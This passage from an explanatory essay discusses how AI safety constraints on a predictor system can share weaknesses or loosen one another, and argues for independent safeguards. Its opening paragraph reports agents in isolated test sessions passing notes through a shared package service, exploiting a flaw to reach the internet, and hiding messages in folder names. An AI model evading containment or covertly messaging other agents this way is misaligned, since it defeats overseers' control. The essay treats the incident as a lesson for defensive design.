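An incident at OpenAI shows how one shared component can undermine protections that seem separate. According to *AI Safety*, OpenAI was testing agents in separate sessions without general internet access, but the sessions shared a service for installing software packages, and that service had limited internet access. Agents got around the separation by leaving notes in the service for agents in other sessions, and got around the network restriction by exploiting a flaw in the service to reach the public internet. OpenAI erased the notes when it rebuilt the service after a failure, but the agents started again by writing messages in folder names.

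The incident provides little evidence about how a restricted predictor would behave, but good evidence about how to design restrictions. Anyone who counted "separate sessions" and "no internet" as two protections would have missed that both depended on the same service. An audit of Scientist AI for the same problem would list the records, programs and people each limit depends on, and check whether any of them appears under more than one limit.

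### Limits that loosen one another

Even without a shared cause, tightening one constraint can lead developers to loosen another. A network without memory is inconvenient for long projects, so users will want to include earlier results in each query. Reading 100,000 tokens takes a network at least 100 times as many operations as reading 1,000, so developers who want to keep the network the same size must raise the compute bound.

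In the earlier illustration of hidden planning, increasing the budget from 10^13 to 10^15 operations reduced the penalty for a fixed plan from about 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent. If keeping the network stateless meant using longer queries that required this increase, the queries would restore the missing history and the larger budget would weaken the pressure against planning. This could be worse than giving the network a small memory that engineers could read and erase.

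The compute bound and the output restriction interact in a similar way. A small or shallow network will make more mistakes on difficult questions, and the Explainer is meant to compensate for them. A tight compute limit on each call therefore leads to more calls, and if the system releases the Explainer's statements, its output includes text as well as the single number.

This tradeoff can still be worthwhile, because people can inspect the statements more easily than the network's internal calculations. Engineers could keep much of the benefit by letting auditors read the statements while other users receive only the number. But the statements could still mislead the auditors, so the output restriction would no longer protect everyone.

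Because of these interactions, developers can't calculate the whole system's safety by multiplying the failure rates of its parts. If they measured the compute bound with short queries and statelessness with a large network, neither result would apply to a small network that reads long histories and calls itself 220 times.

### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Other pairs of constraints, such as consequence-invariant training and an output restriction, complement each other much better. The training could fail if developers repeatedly chose saved versions of the model by their results in the world. The output restriction could fail if a customer connected the model's numerical output to too many decisions. Neither mistake causes the other, and different people would usually make them at different times.

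The hospital's rule that the network may only choose between two approved drugs would still limit the harm if training accidentally produced a goal. If the hospital later used the network's output more widely, the training might still have prevented a goal from forming. If each protection failed independently with probability 0.05, both would fail with probability 0.0025. But a single company could undermine both by training the network on sales and using its answers to place orders automatically, so the independence would be more credible if an outside organisation controlled one of the protections.

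Dung and Mai argue that developers should often prioritise safeguards with different failure modes, even over more reliable ones. Suppose an existing safeguard fails 5 per cent of the time. If a second safeguard also failed 5 per cent of the time, but shared four fifths of its failures with the first, both would fail together 4 per cent of the time. If the second instead failed 20 per cent of the time, but independently of the first, both would fail together 1 per cent of the time.

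This suggests combining the inference network with simple checks that don't use its estimates. *AI Safety* proposes supplementing the predictor with ordinary software controls, independent verifiers and monitoring, which it describes as "heterogeneous and partially independent". If an agent proposes to install a software patch, the network might estimate whether the patch would interrupt an essential service, while a program checks whether the agent has permission to change that service. The program would reject an unauthorised patch even if the network wrongly rated it harmless. This protection would disappear if the program took its list of permitted targets from the network's answers.

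In a theoretical analysis of seven alignment methods, including Scientist AI, and seven failure modes, Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that the methods share many failure modes but also differ in notable ways. They note that Scientist AI's new architecture and training may be difficult to combine with the usual way of building language models, and that finding out would require experiments. They suggest that even if the methods can't be used together, developers could keep a different one in reserve in case conditions change.

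Human review can add independence too, but only if reviewers have evidence of their own. A toxicologist who read only the Explainer's statements about the contaminated batch might make the same mistake as the network and approve the compound, while one who repeated the animal study with a fresh batch would see the liver damage.
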